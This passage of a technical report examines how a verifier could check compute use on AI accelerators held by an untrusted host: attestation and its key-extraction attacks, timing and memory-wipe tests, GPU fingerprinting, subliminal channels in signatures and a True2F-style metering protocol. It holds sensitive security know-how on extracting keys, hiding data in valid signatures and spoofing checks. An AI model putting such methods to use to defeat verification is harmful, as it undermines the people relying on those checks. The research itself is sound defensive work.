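All of this depends on the attestation key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract such keys. Their attack, TEE.fail, works on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. In some cases, the researchers obtained keys from fully updated machines that Intel's attestation system still rated as trustworthy.

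The products affected by TEE.fail include the TEEs in Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, as well as AMD's SEV-SNP. Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted servers with older DDR4 memory. Nvidia's confidential computing also depends on the CPU, so with a CPU key extracted through TEE.fail, the researchers could run AI workloads without any TEE protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation.

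The CPU makers do not consider this a flaw they must fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Nvidia's goals had been more ambitious. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against devices that eavesdrop on memory connections among them, but excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". However, Nvidia relies on the CPU makers to protect that memory, and they exclude these attacks.

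The CPU makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud, where the operator guards its buildings and would lose its customers if it attacked them. In a compute agreement, the host is the suspected attacker, and it has the machine in its own building, its own technicians and as much time as it wants. A report signed by one of these CPUs is therefore weak evidence unless something else shows that nobody has tampered with the server.

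The number of servers a host can impersonate with one stolen key depends partly on the verifier's records. If the verifier doesn't track which device signed which report, the host might be able to use one key to sign reports for a whole data centre. If each server must report under its own registered identity, the host has to extract a key from every server it wants to impersonate, which means up to 1,250 keys for 10,000 accelerators in servers of eight. That would take considerable labour, but probably not more than a state could manage.

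A small meter may be easier to protect than a server. If it keeps its keys and working data on its own chip, an attacker can't read them from an external memory connection. A state laboratory might still get into the chip, so the meter would also need a tamper-evident enclosure and inspections.

Some attacks need no physical access. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen works from 2022 to 2026 that found security flaws in Intel's or AMD's TEEs, many of which require firmware updates to fix. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists one from February 2025 that undermines the signature check. Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking updates to microcode, the lowest level of a processor's software, which let attackers load malicious updates. A verifier must therefore be able to withdraw approval of a firmware version quickly.

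### Replacing signature algorithms in finished chips

Attestation would also fail if someone could forge the signatures without stealing a key. The chip checks the vendor's signature on firmware with a public key fixed at manufacture, and signs its attestation key with its fused private key. A host that could forge the vendor's signature could load altered firmware that the chip would accept, and one that could forge the chip's signature could write its own reports.

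Many current devices use elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge. Nvidia (2025) lists one of these, P-384, for attesting its network devices. Post-quantum algorithms should resist such a computer, but a finished chip may be unable to switch to them. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to switch faster. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* adds that operators should plan to replace hardware where necessary. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security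 Systems*, new commercial equipment for these systems must support post-quantum algorithms from 2027, and by 2030 the government will phase out older equipment that can't.

The NSA specifies LMS or XMSS for signing firmware and ML-DSA-87 for general signatures (Stern, 2026). The security of LMS and XMSS depends only on a hash function, but each key can sign only a limited number of messages, and the signer must never use the same part of the key twice. These schemes suit a vendor that signs a few releases a year better than a meter, which would sign reports constantly and might reuse part of a key if a host could reset its memory. ML-DSA-87 signatures take up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for P-384, so a meter that uses them needs enough memory and bandwidth.

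A software update can't fully repair an existing chip. It could add a post-quantum attestation key, but the read-only code would still accept firmware with a signature forged under the old algorithm. That firmware could then misuse the new key. A new chip can avoid this if its read-only code requires two signatures based on different mathematics, so an attacker would have to break both.

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related encryption standard. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sees no real threat to either standard. An IBM cryptographer told ITPro that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough for the attack.

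On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

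The algorithms in today's chips may be broken while the chips are still in use, although the announcement doesn't establish that P-384, or any other algorithm in an attestation chain, is weak. It is a reason to require NIST's post-quantum signatures in any new meter, and to decide in advance how to treat older devices if their algorithm is broken. Verifiers should also store reports as they arrive, with a trusted record of the date. Otherwise, once an algorithm is broken, nobody could distinguish an old report from a newly forged one.

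### Accepting or rejecting a report

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what Nvidia's tools check when they verify a GPU's attestation report, including the nonce, signatures, certificates, measurements and debug settings. A verifier that doesn't trust the host needs several more checks. Together, these checks can establish which firmware the GPU loaded, but not whether its compute count is accurate.

| Check | Accept only if | What a failure may mean |
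|---|---|---|
| Freshness | The report contains the nonce that the verifier just sent | The host resent an old report |
| Signature | The signature is valid and the certificate's firmware hash matches the report | Someone edited the report |
| Certificates | The chain ends in the verifier's own copy of the vendor's root certificate, and no certificate has expired or been revoked | The device is fake, or its key is no longer trusted |
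| Identity | The device is on the register of declared chips and appears only once | One device or stolen key is answering for several |
| Measurements | Every hash is on the parties' own approved list | The firmware or hardware settings have changed |
| Version | The firmware is no older than the agreed minimum | The host reinstalled a flawed release |
| Settings | Secure boot is on and debugging is off | Someone may be able to alter or inspect the running code |
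| CPU | The CPU's report passes the same checks | Unapproved software is relaying the messages |
| Algorithms | The parties still accept every signature algorithm in the chain | Someone may have forged a signature |
| Custody | Seals, cameras or inspections show no tampering | Someone may have extracted the key |

A device that hasn't been tampered with can also fail attestation. Nvidia can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel on some Hopper GPUs, which changes the measurements. Nvidia warns that drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so a GPU repaired this way fails attestation with them. The verifier should still reject the failed report, but ask for a new one generated with an updated driver before accusing the host of cheating.

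## Testing a chip without trusting its keys

A host that extracts an attestation key can use it on any computer. A chip's speed, memory capacity and tiny manufacturing irregularities are harder to copy, so researchers have built tests that rely on them instead. The verifier sets a task that only the claimed device, in the claimed state, should be able to finish before a deadline, and rejects any answer that is late or wrong.

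### Checksums against the clock

In *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems*, Kennell and Jamieson (2003) wanted to check a remote computer before letting it use a file server. They had to establish that it was a real machine, not a simulation, and was running exactly the expected operating-system kernel. A hash of the kernel would not be enough, because a rogue program could keep a clean copy in memory and hash that.

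Their test adds up the contents of the kernel's memory in a scrambled order that changes with every test. As it reads, it mixes in the number of misses in the translation lookaside buffer, a small table where the processor keeps recently used memory addresses. A real processor updates this table automatically, but a simulator has to track every entry in software. Simulators were typically at least ten times slower than real machines even without this extra work, so a simulated computer would miss the deadline.

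This approach became known as software-based attestation, and it has several weak points:

- The attacker can run an altered checksum program over a clean copy of the original. This is a memory copy attack, and it works if the extra steps fit within the deadline.
- Someone may find a faster way to compute the checksum than the verifier knows of.
- The machine can pass the challenge to a faster one.
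- The machine can load different software as soon as it has passed.

Kennell and Jamieson accepted that attacks were possible and argued only that some users could live with the risk.

### SAGE: a checksum that fills the GPU

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Nvidia's A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100. Its verifier runs in SGX, an Intel TEE, on the CPU of the same server. The verifier sends the GPU a checksum program and fresh random numbers, times the reply, and recomputes the checksum to check the answer.

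The program computes a checksum of its own code. Each intermediate result determines where the program reads next, so an attacker can't predict which reads will touch altered code. A read from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 clock cycles. An attacker could use the wait for other work, so SAGE fills it with additions and bit shifts that also affect the checksum. The program runs 2,048 threads on each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors, the blocks that do its computing, and the threads together use every register, the fastest storage on the chip. Altered code that needs more registers has to use slower memory, where an access takes about 30 cycles instead of 4.

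Over 100 runs, the unaltered program took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, which a GPU running the unaltered program would miss about once in 200 runs. They then lengthened the program's 428-instruction loop by one instruction that does nothing. The fastest run then took 0.4966 seconds, missing the deadline by 0.2 milliseconds.

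But that program lacked one of SAGE's defences. To stop memory copy attacks, the full design rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs, and the A100 can't reload changed instructions fast enough to stay busy:

| Version of the program | Time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Time to recompute on an AMD CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 0.49 s | 99% | 22 s |
| Self-modifying | 0.13 s | 75% | 10 s |
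| Self-modifying, with an added inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 497 s |

At 75% of peak speed, the GPU has idle time in which an attacker could hide extra instructions. The inner loop removes the idle time, but the CPU then needs over eight minutes to check one answer, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. They think a small hardware change, an instruction that clears the GPU's instruction cache, would solve the problem.

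Once the GPU passes the test, it and the verifier agree on a secret key. The program on the GPU then accepts only commands authenticated with that key, which makes it hard to swap in other software between the test and the real work.

### The timer and the fastest program

Ivanov and colleagues set out to protect a server's owner from remote attackers who control its software, so they trust the CPU, the GPU's hardware and firmware, and the stated clock speed. In a compute agreement, the owner is the one who might cheat, and could fake the timer's report using keys extracted from Intel's TEE. The owner could also run the GPU 1% faster, which would save nearly 5 milliseconds, more than the 3.6 milliseconds that the extra instruction added on average. A verifier would need its own timer close to the GPU and some way to check the clock speed.

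The deadline also depends on knowing the fastest possible program. The checksum ran at the GPU's peak, which shows that the GPU was busy but not that all of its work was necessary. In a 2022 version of the paper, Ivanov and colleagues argued from this peak speed that nobody could make the checksum faster, but they dropped the argument in the 2023 version. Nvidia publishes little about the A100's machine instructions, so the researchers had to work out the format themselves. Their hand-tuned program ran about 230% faster than a version optimised by Nvidia's own assembler, so an ordinary program can be much slower than the fastest one. Gligor and Woo have designed checksums that provably allow no shortcut, but their proof covers an idealised computer, and Ivanov and colleagues leave extending it to GPUs for future work.

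A GPU outside the server could also help it pass the test. Ivanov and colleagues reply that using a GPU on another machine would add a network delay, and that the verifier can adjust the length of the test until this delay shows. But in their published results the deadline leaves 2.3 milliseconds of slack, and another GPU in the same building may be only microseconds away. A newer GPU could finish early and have plenty of time to send the answer back. The verifier could disconnect the server during the test or, if it knows about every GPU on the site, test them all at once so that none is free to help.

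SAGE's checksum uses the GPU's general arithmetic units. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead proposes a task for the tensor cores, which specialise in multiplying matrices and do over 90% of the computing in the largest AI workloads. The GPU multiplies two matrices A and B, each with about 8,000 rows and columns, and returns the product C. The verifier checks C by picking a random vector r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. Each check takes roughly 2,700 times less arithmetic than the multiplication. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product passes each check at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 checks is at most about one in a million. The verifier does far less computing than in SAGE, although rounding errors on a real GPU would require some tolerance in the comparison.

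### Asking what is in memory

A memory challenge tests what a machine is storing. The verifier asks for the data at a random position and times the reply. Cankaya estimates that a server can read its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server over a fast network takes 1 to 2 microseconds.

If the verifier subtracts the fixed delay of its own connection, it can set the deadline at 0.55 microseconds, halfway between a local reply at 0.1 and the quickest remote reply at 1.0. Measurement noise can then reach about 0.45 microseconds in either direction before an honest server fails or a dishonest one passes. Cankaya cites a test of PCIe, the connection between a server's processor and its other devices, in which 99.9% of readings fell within 0.08 microseconds. That would be precise enough, but the timing device has to sit at the server, and the reply has to bypass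 the operating system's network software, whose delays vary much more.

Averaging many replies reduces random noise, but it helps little if the host moves only a small part of the data to another server. With 5% moved, the average reply slows by less than 0.1 microseconds. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated a timing test that can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

To show that a machine holds no hidden model or training run, the verifier can have the host fill all of its memory with incompressible, random-looking data. The verifier then asks for the data at random positions, under a deadline. If the host has kept back 1% of the memory, 300 challenges have a 95% chance of hitting at least one missing piece, by the sampling formula given earlier. A successful wipe shows only what the memory held at that moment, but to do hidden work afterwards, the host would have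 to bring the data back in over cables that the verifier can watch.

### The first wiping tests

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun testing this. As samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*, it started with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, and wiped over 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory along with an attached solid-state disk.

A full rack needs 500 terabytes of fill, which would take two to three hours to send over a typical link, so Amodo has the machine generate the data from a short seed. The host could then discard some of the data and regenerate it on request. To prevent this, the method computes each value by hashing earlier ones, and the verifier asks only for values that take many hashes to rebuild, with a minimum of 65,536 for ordinary server memory. Amodo's CPU managed 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond allowed for a reply, so it could not rebuild a value in time,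 but a processor about 1.6 times as fast could.

Most of the hashing goes into intermediate values that the machine doesn't keep. In one calculation, filling 130 GiB took over 2,000 hashes for each value stored and about 61 hours in total. Splitting the memory into smaller blocks cut this sharply. samdorey estimates, from tests on hardware with H200 GPUs (the successor to the H100), that filling one compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. Filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take over 24 hours, based on a 1-terabyte drive that was advertised at 4,000 MB per second but averaged about 160.

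Amodo expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, mainly for the operating system and drivers. That is still enough to hold a small model of about 500 million parameters at 16 bits each.

Amodo assumes the one-millisecond limit and has not yet measured it. The limit is also far too long to reveal a copy of the data held on another machine. By Cankaya's figures, a neighbouring server could return the missing data in 2 microseconds, 500 times faster than the limit requires. With this limit, the verifier must either disconnect the machine first or wipe every machine within reach at the same time.

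### Recognising an individual chip

A timed checksum can show that a chip is fast enough, but not which chip it is. Chips of the same model differ slightly because of manufacturing variation. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used small speed differences between a GPU's execution units to tell apart nominally identical devices, even from a web page.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, made latency maps of a GPU by measuring how many clock cycles each multiprocessor takes to read from different parts of memory. They ran an RTX 5090 graphics card at full load for six hours and took 358 maps. Every map had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. The typical reading varied by 0.09 cycles, about 0.025% of the average latency.

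Alpay and Alpay rented five GPUs, each a different model, but their figure of 100% separation comes from two of them, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They took one latency profile from each multiprocessor, 358 in all, and matched each profile to its nearest neighbour among the rest. Every profile matched one from the same card. But the two cards are different products, with different numbers of multiprocessors and amounts of cache, so the test doesn't show that a latency map can distinguish two cards of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and cite earlier research for that claim.

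The maps are better evidence of a chip's model. Nvidia's B200 has two pieces of silicon in one package. Its map showed two groups of 74 multiprocessors, with a delay of 30 cycles for reads that cross from one piece to the other. The map of an older V100 showed no such division. A verifier could use these differences to catch a host that had replaced one model with another.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested the harder case of telling apart GPUs of the same model, using 24 H200s. In their program, the multiprocessors race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it depends on small differences between chips. A seed sets random delays and selects which threads compete, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Tee and Happel ran two seeds ten times each on every GPU, for a total of 480 runs, and each run took about 2.9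 seconds. They used eight of each ten runs as a reference and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs.

Twenty-four chips are far fewer than a data centre contains. At 98.8% accuracy, one round of checks on 10,000 honest chips would produce about 120 mismatches, and accuracy would probably fall as the number of possible matches grew. A host with 10,000 chips could also search among them for a close match to the chip it wanted to replace. Ten thousand chips form about 50 million pairs that might look alike, compared with 276 for 24 chips.

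### Enrolment, ageing and imitation

A matching fingerprint shows that this is the same chip the verifier recorded at enrolment, but not that the chip was trustworthy then. A chip that already contained a hardware trojan would keep matching. If the host ran the enrolment, it could have enrolled a decoy. Tee and Happel would enrol chips before sale, which keeps the host out of the process, but the vendor could still cheat. A match also gives little evidence about the firmware. A latency map relies on the GPU's own clock, so altered firmware might even be able to falsify the readings.

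The host must also be unable to replay a recorded fingerprint. A latency map is easy to replay because it barely changes between measurements. Tee and Happel's seeds address this because the verifier can use each seed once and keep the rest secret. Weekly checks for five years would need about 260 seeds. With eight reference runs per seed, enrolment would take around 100 minutes per chip.

Chips also change as they age. Six hours on one card is little evidence about years of service, and Tee and Happel have not yet tested their fingerprints across temperatures, restarts or transport. A verifier could accept looser matches as a chip gets older, but that would make it easier to substitute another chip. It could instead record a new reference periodically, under the same supervision as the first.

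Finally, someone might build a program that imitates a chip by predicting its response to a new seed before the deadline. Tee and Happel have not tested whether anyone can do this, or whether a host could speed up their fingerprinting program enough to hide a delay. They developed the fingerprinting program by trial and error because Nvidia doesn't publish the inner workings of its GPUs, which makes it hard to prove that imitation is impossible. They suggest using many fingerprinting programs and holding some in reserve. The verifier would still have to run the reserve programs on every chip at enrolment, where the host could not observe them.

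## Letting the host check every output of the device

Fingerprints and timing tests can show which chip is present, but not whether what it reports is true. Another approach is to check everything the device sends out, without examining its inside. If the certified behaviour permits exactly one output at each step, and the host can work out that output on its own computer, the host can block anything else. A backdoor in the device then can't use those outputs to send out the host's secrets. An operation with this property is host-checkable.

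Random numbers are the main obstacle to checking every output. Keys and many kinds of signatures require them, and a device that can choose these numbers freely can encode a message in them.

### How a valid signature can carry a secret

This problem first came up in arms control. In 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that the Soviets needed digitally signed messages that they could verify and the Americans could not forge. Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, discovered that such signatures could hide other information. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one of the 1,000 silos. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the Soviets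 would have built the cryptographic module for each silo, although a blog reader disputed some of the missile history.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever one it receives, finds the expected text and lets the message through. The receiver also notes which of the two arrived, and so learns one extra bit.

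Signatures can carry far more than this. In a scheme by ElGamal, everyone knows a prime p and a base w. The signer has a secret key u and publishes k = w^u mod p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random r that shares no factor with p − 1, computes x = w^r mod p, and solves

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

for y. The signature is the pair (x, y), and anyone can check that k^x · x^y = w^m mod p. To leak a secret, the signer simply uses it in place of r. A receiver who knows u can then recover it as (m − ux)/y mod (p − 1).

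For example, let p = 23, w = 5 and u = 6, so k = 8. To sign m = 9 while leaking the number 7, the device sets r = 7 and gets x = 17 and y = 15. The signature passes the public check, but the accomplice computes (9 − 6 × 17)/15 mod 22 and gets 7. With numbers of realistic size, one signature can hide a couple of hundred bits. The accomplice needs the signing key, which a vendor that installs keys at the factory would have.

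A device can also leak without sharing its signing key. It makes a signature, applies a secret function to it, and checks the first bit of the result. If this doesn't match the bit it is sending, it discards the signature and tries again with a new random number. Sending one bit per signature takes two tries on average, and sending eight takes 256. At eight bits per signature, a meter that signed one report an hour could leak a 256-bit key in 32 hours. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) proves that a generic attack exists against every randomised algorithm.

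Young and Yung gave the name kleptography to attacks in which rigged cryptographic devices leak through such hidden channels. In their version, the device contains the attacker's public key, and only someone with the matching private key can read the leak. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* that taking one device apart would reveal the backdoor but wouldn't help anyone read what other devices had leaked. They cite Dual EC, a random-number generator that NIST standardised and later withdrew, as a possible real case. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about US intelligence, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway studied algorithm-substitution attacks, their term for replacing an honest encryption program with one that leaks. They found an almost undetectable attack on any randomised symmetric encryption scheme that keeps no memory of earlier messages.

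### Removing the randomness or scrambling it

The simplest remedy is to leave the device no choice in what it outputs. Some signature schemes, such as BLS and RSA Full Domain Hash, are unique, meaning that each message has exactly one valid signature under a given public key. If the signature verifies, the host knows the device could not have sent a different valid one.

Requiring the signer to avoid randomness isn't enough. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, derives its equivalent of r from the secret key and the message, so an honest signer always produces the same signature for a given message. But a signature made with a different r will also verify, and the host can't detect the change without the secret key.

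Some values also have to be unpredictable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the starting number of an internet connection. If a public rule fixed this number, an outsider could predict it and hijack the connection, so the paper's network gateway gets such numbers from a coin flip between the two parties.

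The second remedy is a reverse firewall, a machine between the device and the outside world that scrambles the random part of each message, destroying anything the device hid in its random numbers. For example, with a suitable encryption scheme, the firewall can turn one encryption of a text into another without being able to read the text. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz require that the firewall let an honest device keep working, keep the protocol secure if the device is corrupt, and stop the device from leaking. The firewall knows none of the device's secrets, so a corrupt firewall is no more dangerous than a hostile network. A user can also place several firewalls in a row, and only one of them needs to be honest.

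But many ordinary protocols don't allow this scrambling. To encrypt a long file, most software uses a fast cipher with a random key, then sends that key under slower public-key encryption. Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz show in *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls* that a firewall can't repair a badly chosen file key without losing the speed advantage. Signed reports have a similar problem, since changing a signature usually invalidates it. Researchers have since designed reverse firewalls for other uses, including proofs checked by a verifier that doesn't trust its own computer (Ganesh, Magri and Venturi, 2020, *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls for Interactive Proof Systems*).

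### Flipping a coin with a party you distrust

The third remedy is to generate the randomness jointly, so that neither side controls it. Suppose the host and the verifier want four random bits. Each picks four, and they combine the two sets with XOR, which gives 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the verifier picks 0110 and the host picks 1011, the result is 1101.

If the host saw the verifier's bits before picking its own, it could force any result. To get 0000, for example, it would also pick 0110. A commitment prevents this:

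1. The host picks 1011 and sends a commitment to it.
2. The verifier picks 0110 and sends it openly.
3. The host opens the commitment, revealing 1011.
4. The verifier checks 1011 against the commitment, and both sides compute 1101.

The host can't change its bits after step 1, and the verifier can't read them until step 3. If at least one side picks its bits at random, all 16 results are equally likely, whatever the other side does.

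The host can still bias the result by asking for restarts. After step 2 the host knows the result and the verifier doesn't, so a host that dislikes the result can claim that its computer crashed and ask to start again. If it wants the first bit to be 0, its chance is 1/2 with no restarts, 3/4 with one, and 1 − 1/2^(k+1) with k, which is 99.95% for ten restarts. Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol can eliminate this bias if the honest side must still produce a bit after the other quits. The parties can limit the damage by treating an abort as a failure that needs investigation. They can also have the side with less to gain from quitting commit first, because the side that commits first learns the result early.

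### True2F: a login token that the browser checks

*True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) used these techniques to protect users from backdoors in U2F tokens, small USB devices that confirm a login. A website sends a random challenge through the user's browser, and the token signs it together with a counter that goes up at each login. The token uses a different key for each account. A rigged token could hide its secret keys in these signatures, where an attacker who controlled one of the websites could read them.

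A token only makes keys, signs challenges and counts. True2F lets the browser check each deterministic operation using public information, and the browser and token both contribute to every random number. If the token did everything deterministically from one secret seed, the browser could instead check it by repeating every step with a copy of the seed. But malware in the browser could then steal the seed, which would defeat the purpose of having a token.

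To make the master key, the protocol uses a group of prime order q with a generator g, in which computing g^x is easy but recovering x from g^x is infeasible.

1. The browser picks random numbers v and r and sends the commitment c = H(v, r), where H is a hash function.
2. The token picks a random v′ and sends V′ = g^v′.
3. The browser reveals v and r, and computes the public key X = V′ · g^v.
4. The token checks that H(v, r) = c and computes the secret key x = v + v′ mod q.

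The two keys match because g^v′ · g^v = g^(v + v′). For example, take powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat after 11 steps, so q = 11. If v = 3 and v′ = 5, the token sends 2^5 = 9 (mod 23) and the browser computes 9 × 2^3 = 3 (mod 23). The token's secret key is 3 + 5 = 8, which matches because 2^8 = 3 (mod 23). The token can't steer the key because it sends V′ before it learns v. The browser never learns v′. The token performs only one of these exponentiations, compared with at least three in an earlier protocol.

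To make a key for each account, Dauterman and colleagues use a method they call a verifiable identity family. The token feeds the account's identifier into a verifiable random function, which returns a random-looking number y and a proof that y is the right output for that input. The account's secret key is xy and its public key is X^y. The browser checks the proof and computes X^y itself. Only one public key passes this check, so the token can't hide information in its choice of key. Websites that compare keys still can't tell that the keys belong to the same token.

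**Signing.** U2F requires ECDSA, an elliptic-curve relative of the ElGamal scheme, which is not unique. For a secret key x and public key X = g^x, the signer picks a random r, derives c from g^r, and computes s = (H(m) + cx)/r mod q. The signature is (c, s). In True2F's "firewalled" version, the token and browser run the joint key protocol again, so that the token gets r and the browser gets R = g^r. The token signs with r. The browser then computes

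(g^H(m) · X^c)^(1/s)

from the signature, and rejects it unless the result is R or 1/R. One bit of choice is left, since (c, s) and (c, −s) are both valid, so the browser picks one of the two at random.

The browser keeps its own copy of the counters, so it can check that the token signs the correct value. Ordinary tokens often share one counter across all websites, and websites can track a user by comparing its values. True2F instead stores 100 separate counters in 6 KB of memory.

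| | Ordinary U2F token | True2F |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the random numbers | Token | Token and browser together |
| Account keys | Browser can't check them | Browser accepts only one key per account |
| Counter | Often one for all websites | One per account, copied by the browser |
| Login time on the token | 23 ms | 57 ms |
| Whole login request, including the browser | 147 ms | 171 ms |
| Registration time on the token | 64 ms | 109 ms |
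| Token storage used | 70 KB | 85 KB |

The prototype ran on the 24 MHz processor of a standard token used by Google employees. It needed new firmware, but no new hardware or changes to websites.

Dauterman and colleagues make three security claims. If the browser is honest and the token sends nothing that the browser rejects, a website can't distinguish a rigged token from an ideal one. If the token is honest, an attacker who takes over the browser still needs the token to log in to existing accounts. If both are honest, websites can't use the token to track a user, as long as the numbers of accounts and logins stay within set limits. An attacker therefore has to compromise both the token and the browser to get the token's keys. The proofs treat hash functions as perfectly random, and the proofs for account keys also use an idealised version of ECDSA.

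### A metering report on the same lines

A compute meter could use True2F's method, with the meter as the token, the host as the browser and the verifier as the website. The application worked through below is not a published system. The closest published system is the gateway of Cankaya and colleagues, in which the host double-checks every hash that goes to the verifier.

At enrolment, the host and the meter generate a signing key with True2F's joint protocol, and the verifier registers the public key. The verifier has to supervise this step, because the host could otherwise register a key that it keeps on an ordinary computer. The meter uses BLS signatures, whose secret and public keys also have the form x and g^x. Each message has only one valid BLS signature under a given key, so the meter needs no random numbers after enrolment.

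Each hour then goes as follows:

1. The host and the verifier flip coins to make a 128-bit nonce. The host commits first.
2. The host passes the nonce to the meter.
3. The meter signs a report with a fixed format and returns it to the host.
4. The host works out what the report should contain and checks the signature.
5. If everything matches, the host forwards the report at a fixed time. Otherwise it blocks the report and declares a fault.

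| Part of the report | Host's check | Verifier's check |
|---|---|---|
| Meter number | Matches the enrolled meter | On the register, with one report per hour |
| Period | One more than the last | No gaps or repeats |
| Counter | Equals the host's own count from the same inputs | Has not fallen, and has not risen faster than the chip can compute |
| Firmware hash | Equals the hash of the host's copy of the approved firmware | On the approved list |
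| Nonce | The result of the coin flip | The result of the coin flip |
| Signature | Valid under the meter's public key | Valid under the registered key |

The verifier and the host should both contribute to the nonce. The verifier's contribution prevents the host from sending an old report. The host's contribution scrambles any secret command that the verifier might hide in the nonce for a rigged meter. The host should commit first because it gains almost nothing by aborting, since it could reuse an old report only if the same 128-bit nonce came up again. If the verifier committed first, it might restart the process until the nonce contained a short command.

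The meter's count has to match the host's exactly. If the host accepts a count that is one unit too high or too low, because the two may assign an operation to different hours, the meter can report any of three values. This gives it about 1.6 bits per hourly report, enough to leak a 256-bit key in a week. The host could remove the need for this tolerance by putting a marker in the meter's input stream at the end of each hour. It would also have to record or process everything the meter receives.

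The firmware hash is useful to the verifier only if fixed boot code measures the firmware. If the firmware filled in this field itself, a malicious version could copy in the approved hash.

BLS also conflicts with the earlier case for post-quantum signatures, since a large quantum computer could forge BLS signatures. ML-DSA, NIST's general post-quantum scheme, lets a signer make many valid signatures for one message. The hash-based scheme LMS comes closer to allowing only one, because each signature contains a random string that the parties could set to the joint nonce and an index that the host can check. But LMS keys lack the algebraic structure that True2F uses to generate keys jointly, and the True2F paper leaves post-quantum versions to future work.

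### What the verifier still doesn't know

With this design, the host knows that its own randomness went into the meter's key and that each report contains only the agreed facts, even if the meter's maker is hostile. It can know this without imaging the meter's silicon.

The verifier gains much less from the host's checks. Suppose an accelerator does 3 × 10^18 operations in an hour, and the host arranges for half of them to bypass the meter. The meter signs a count of 1.5 × 10^18. The host's check passes because its own count from the meter's inputs is also 1.5 × 10^18, and all of the verifier's checks pass too. If the meter itself is rigged to undercount, the host can choose not to report it. Only the host sees both the inputs and the output, and it has a motive to under-report. True2F doesn't have this conflict of interest, because the browser checks the token on behalf of the user, whom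 a malicious token could harm.

With a host-checked meter, the verifier's problem becomes checking the meter's inputs. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a similar shift in arms control, where inspectors have to verify the information barrier instead of the warhead.

**The verifier could build the meter itself.** Since the host can block leaks, it has less reason to insist on a meter from a vendor it trusts. A verifier that built the meter would have good reason to believe that the counting circuit was sound when it left the factory. This may be the protocol's most useful contribution, because only one side would need to trust the meter's design. But the meter would sit in the host's building, where the host could still open it or route work around it, so the verifier would still need the enclosures and inspections described earlier.

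**The verifier could be a second checker.** If it could also see the meter's inputs, it could recompute the count and catch a rigged meter that the host was protecting. But those inputs might reveal the host's code or data. The parties could limit this risk by recomputing the count for only a random sample of hours, inside a guarded facility that the data can't leave. Recomputing would still miss any work that never reached the meter.

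The host could **commit to its inputs in advance** by sending the verifier a hash of each job before running it. It then couldn't make up a more innocent job after learning which hours the verifier had picked to check, and replaying the declared job could test whether it gives the declared result. The host could still leave some of its jobs undeclared.

Measuring something else can catch omissions from a false count if the host can't adjust the second measurement to match. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists sources including memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. Some of these are not independent of the host. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that users can reset ordinary performance counters, which a secure meter would have to prevent.

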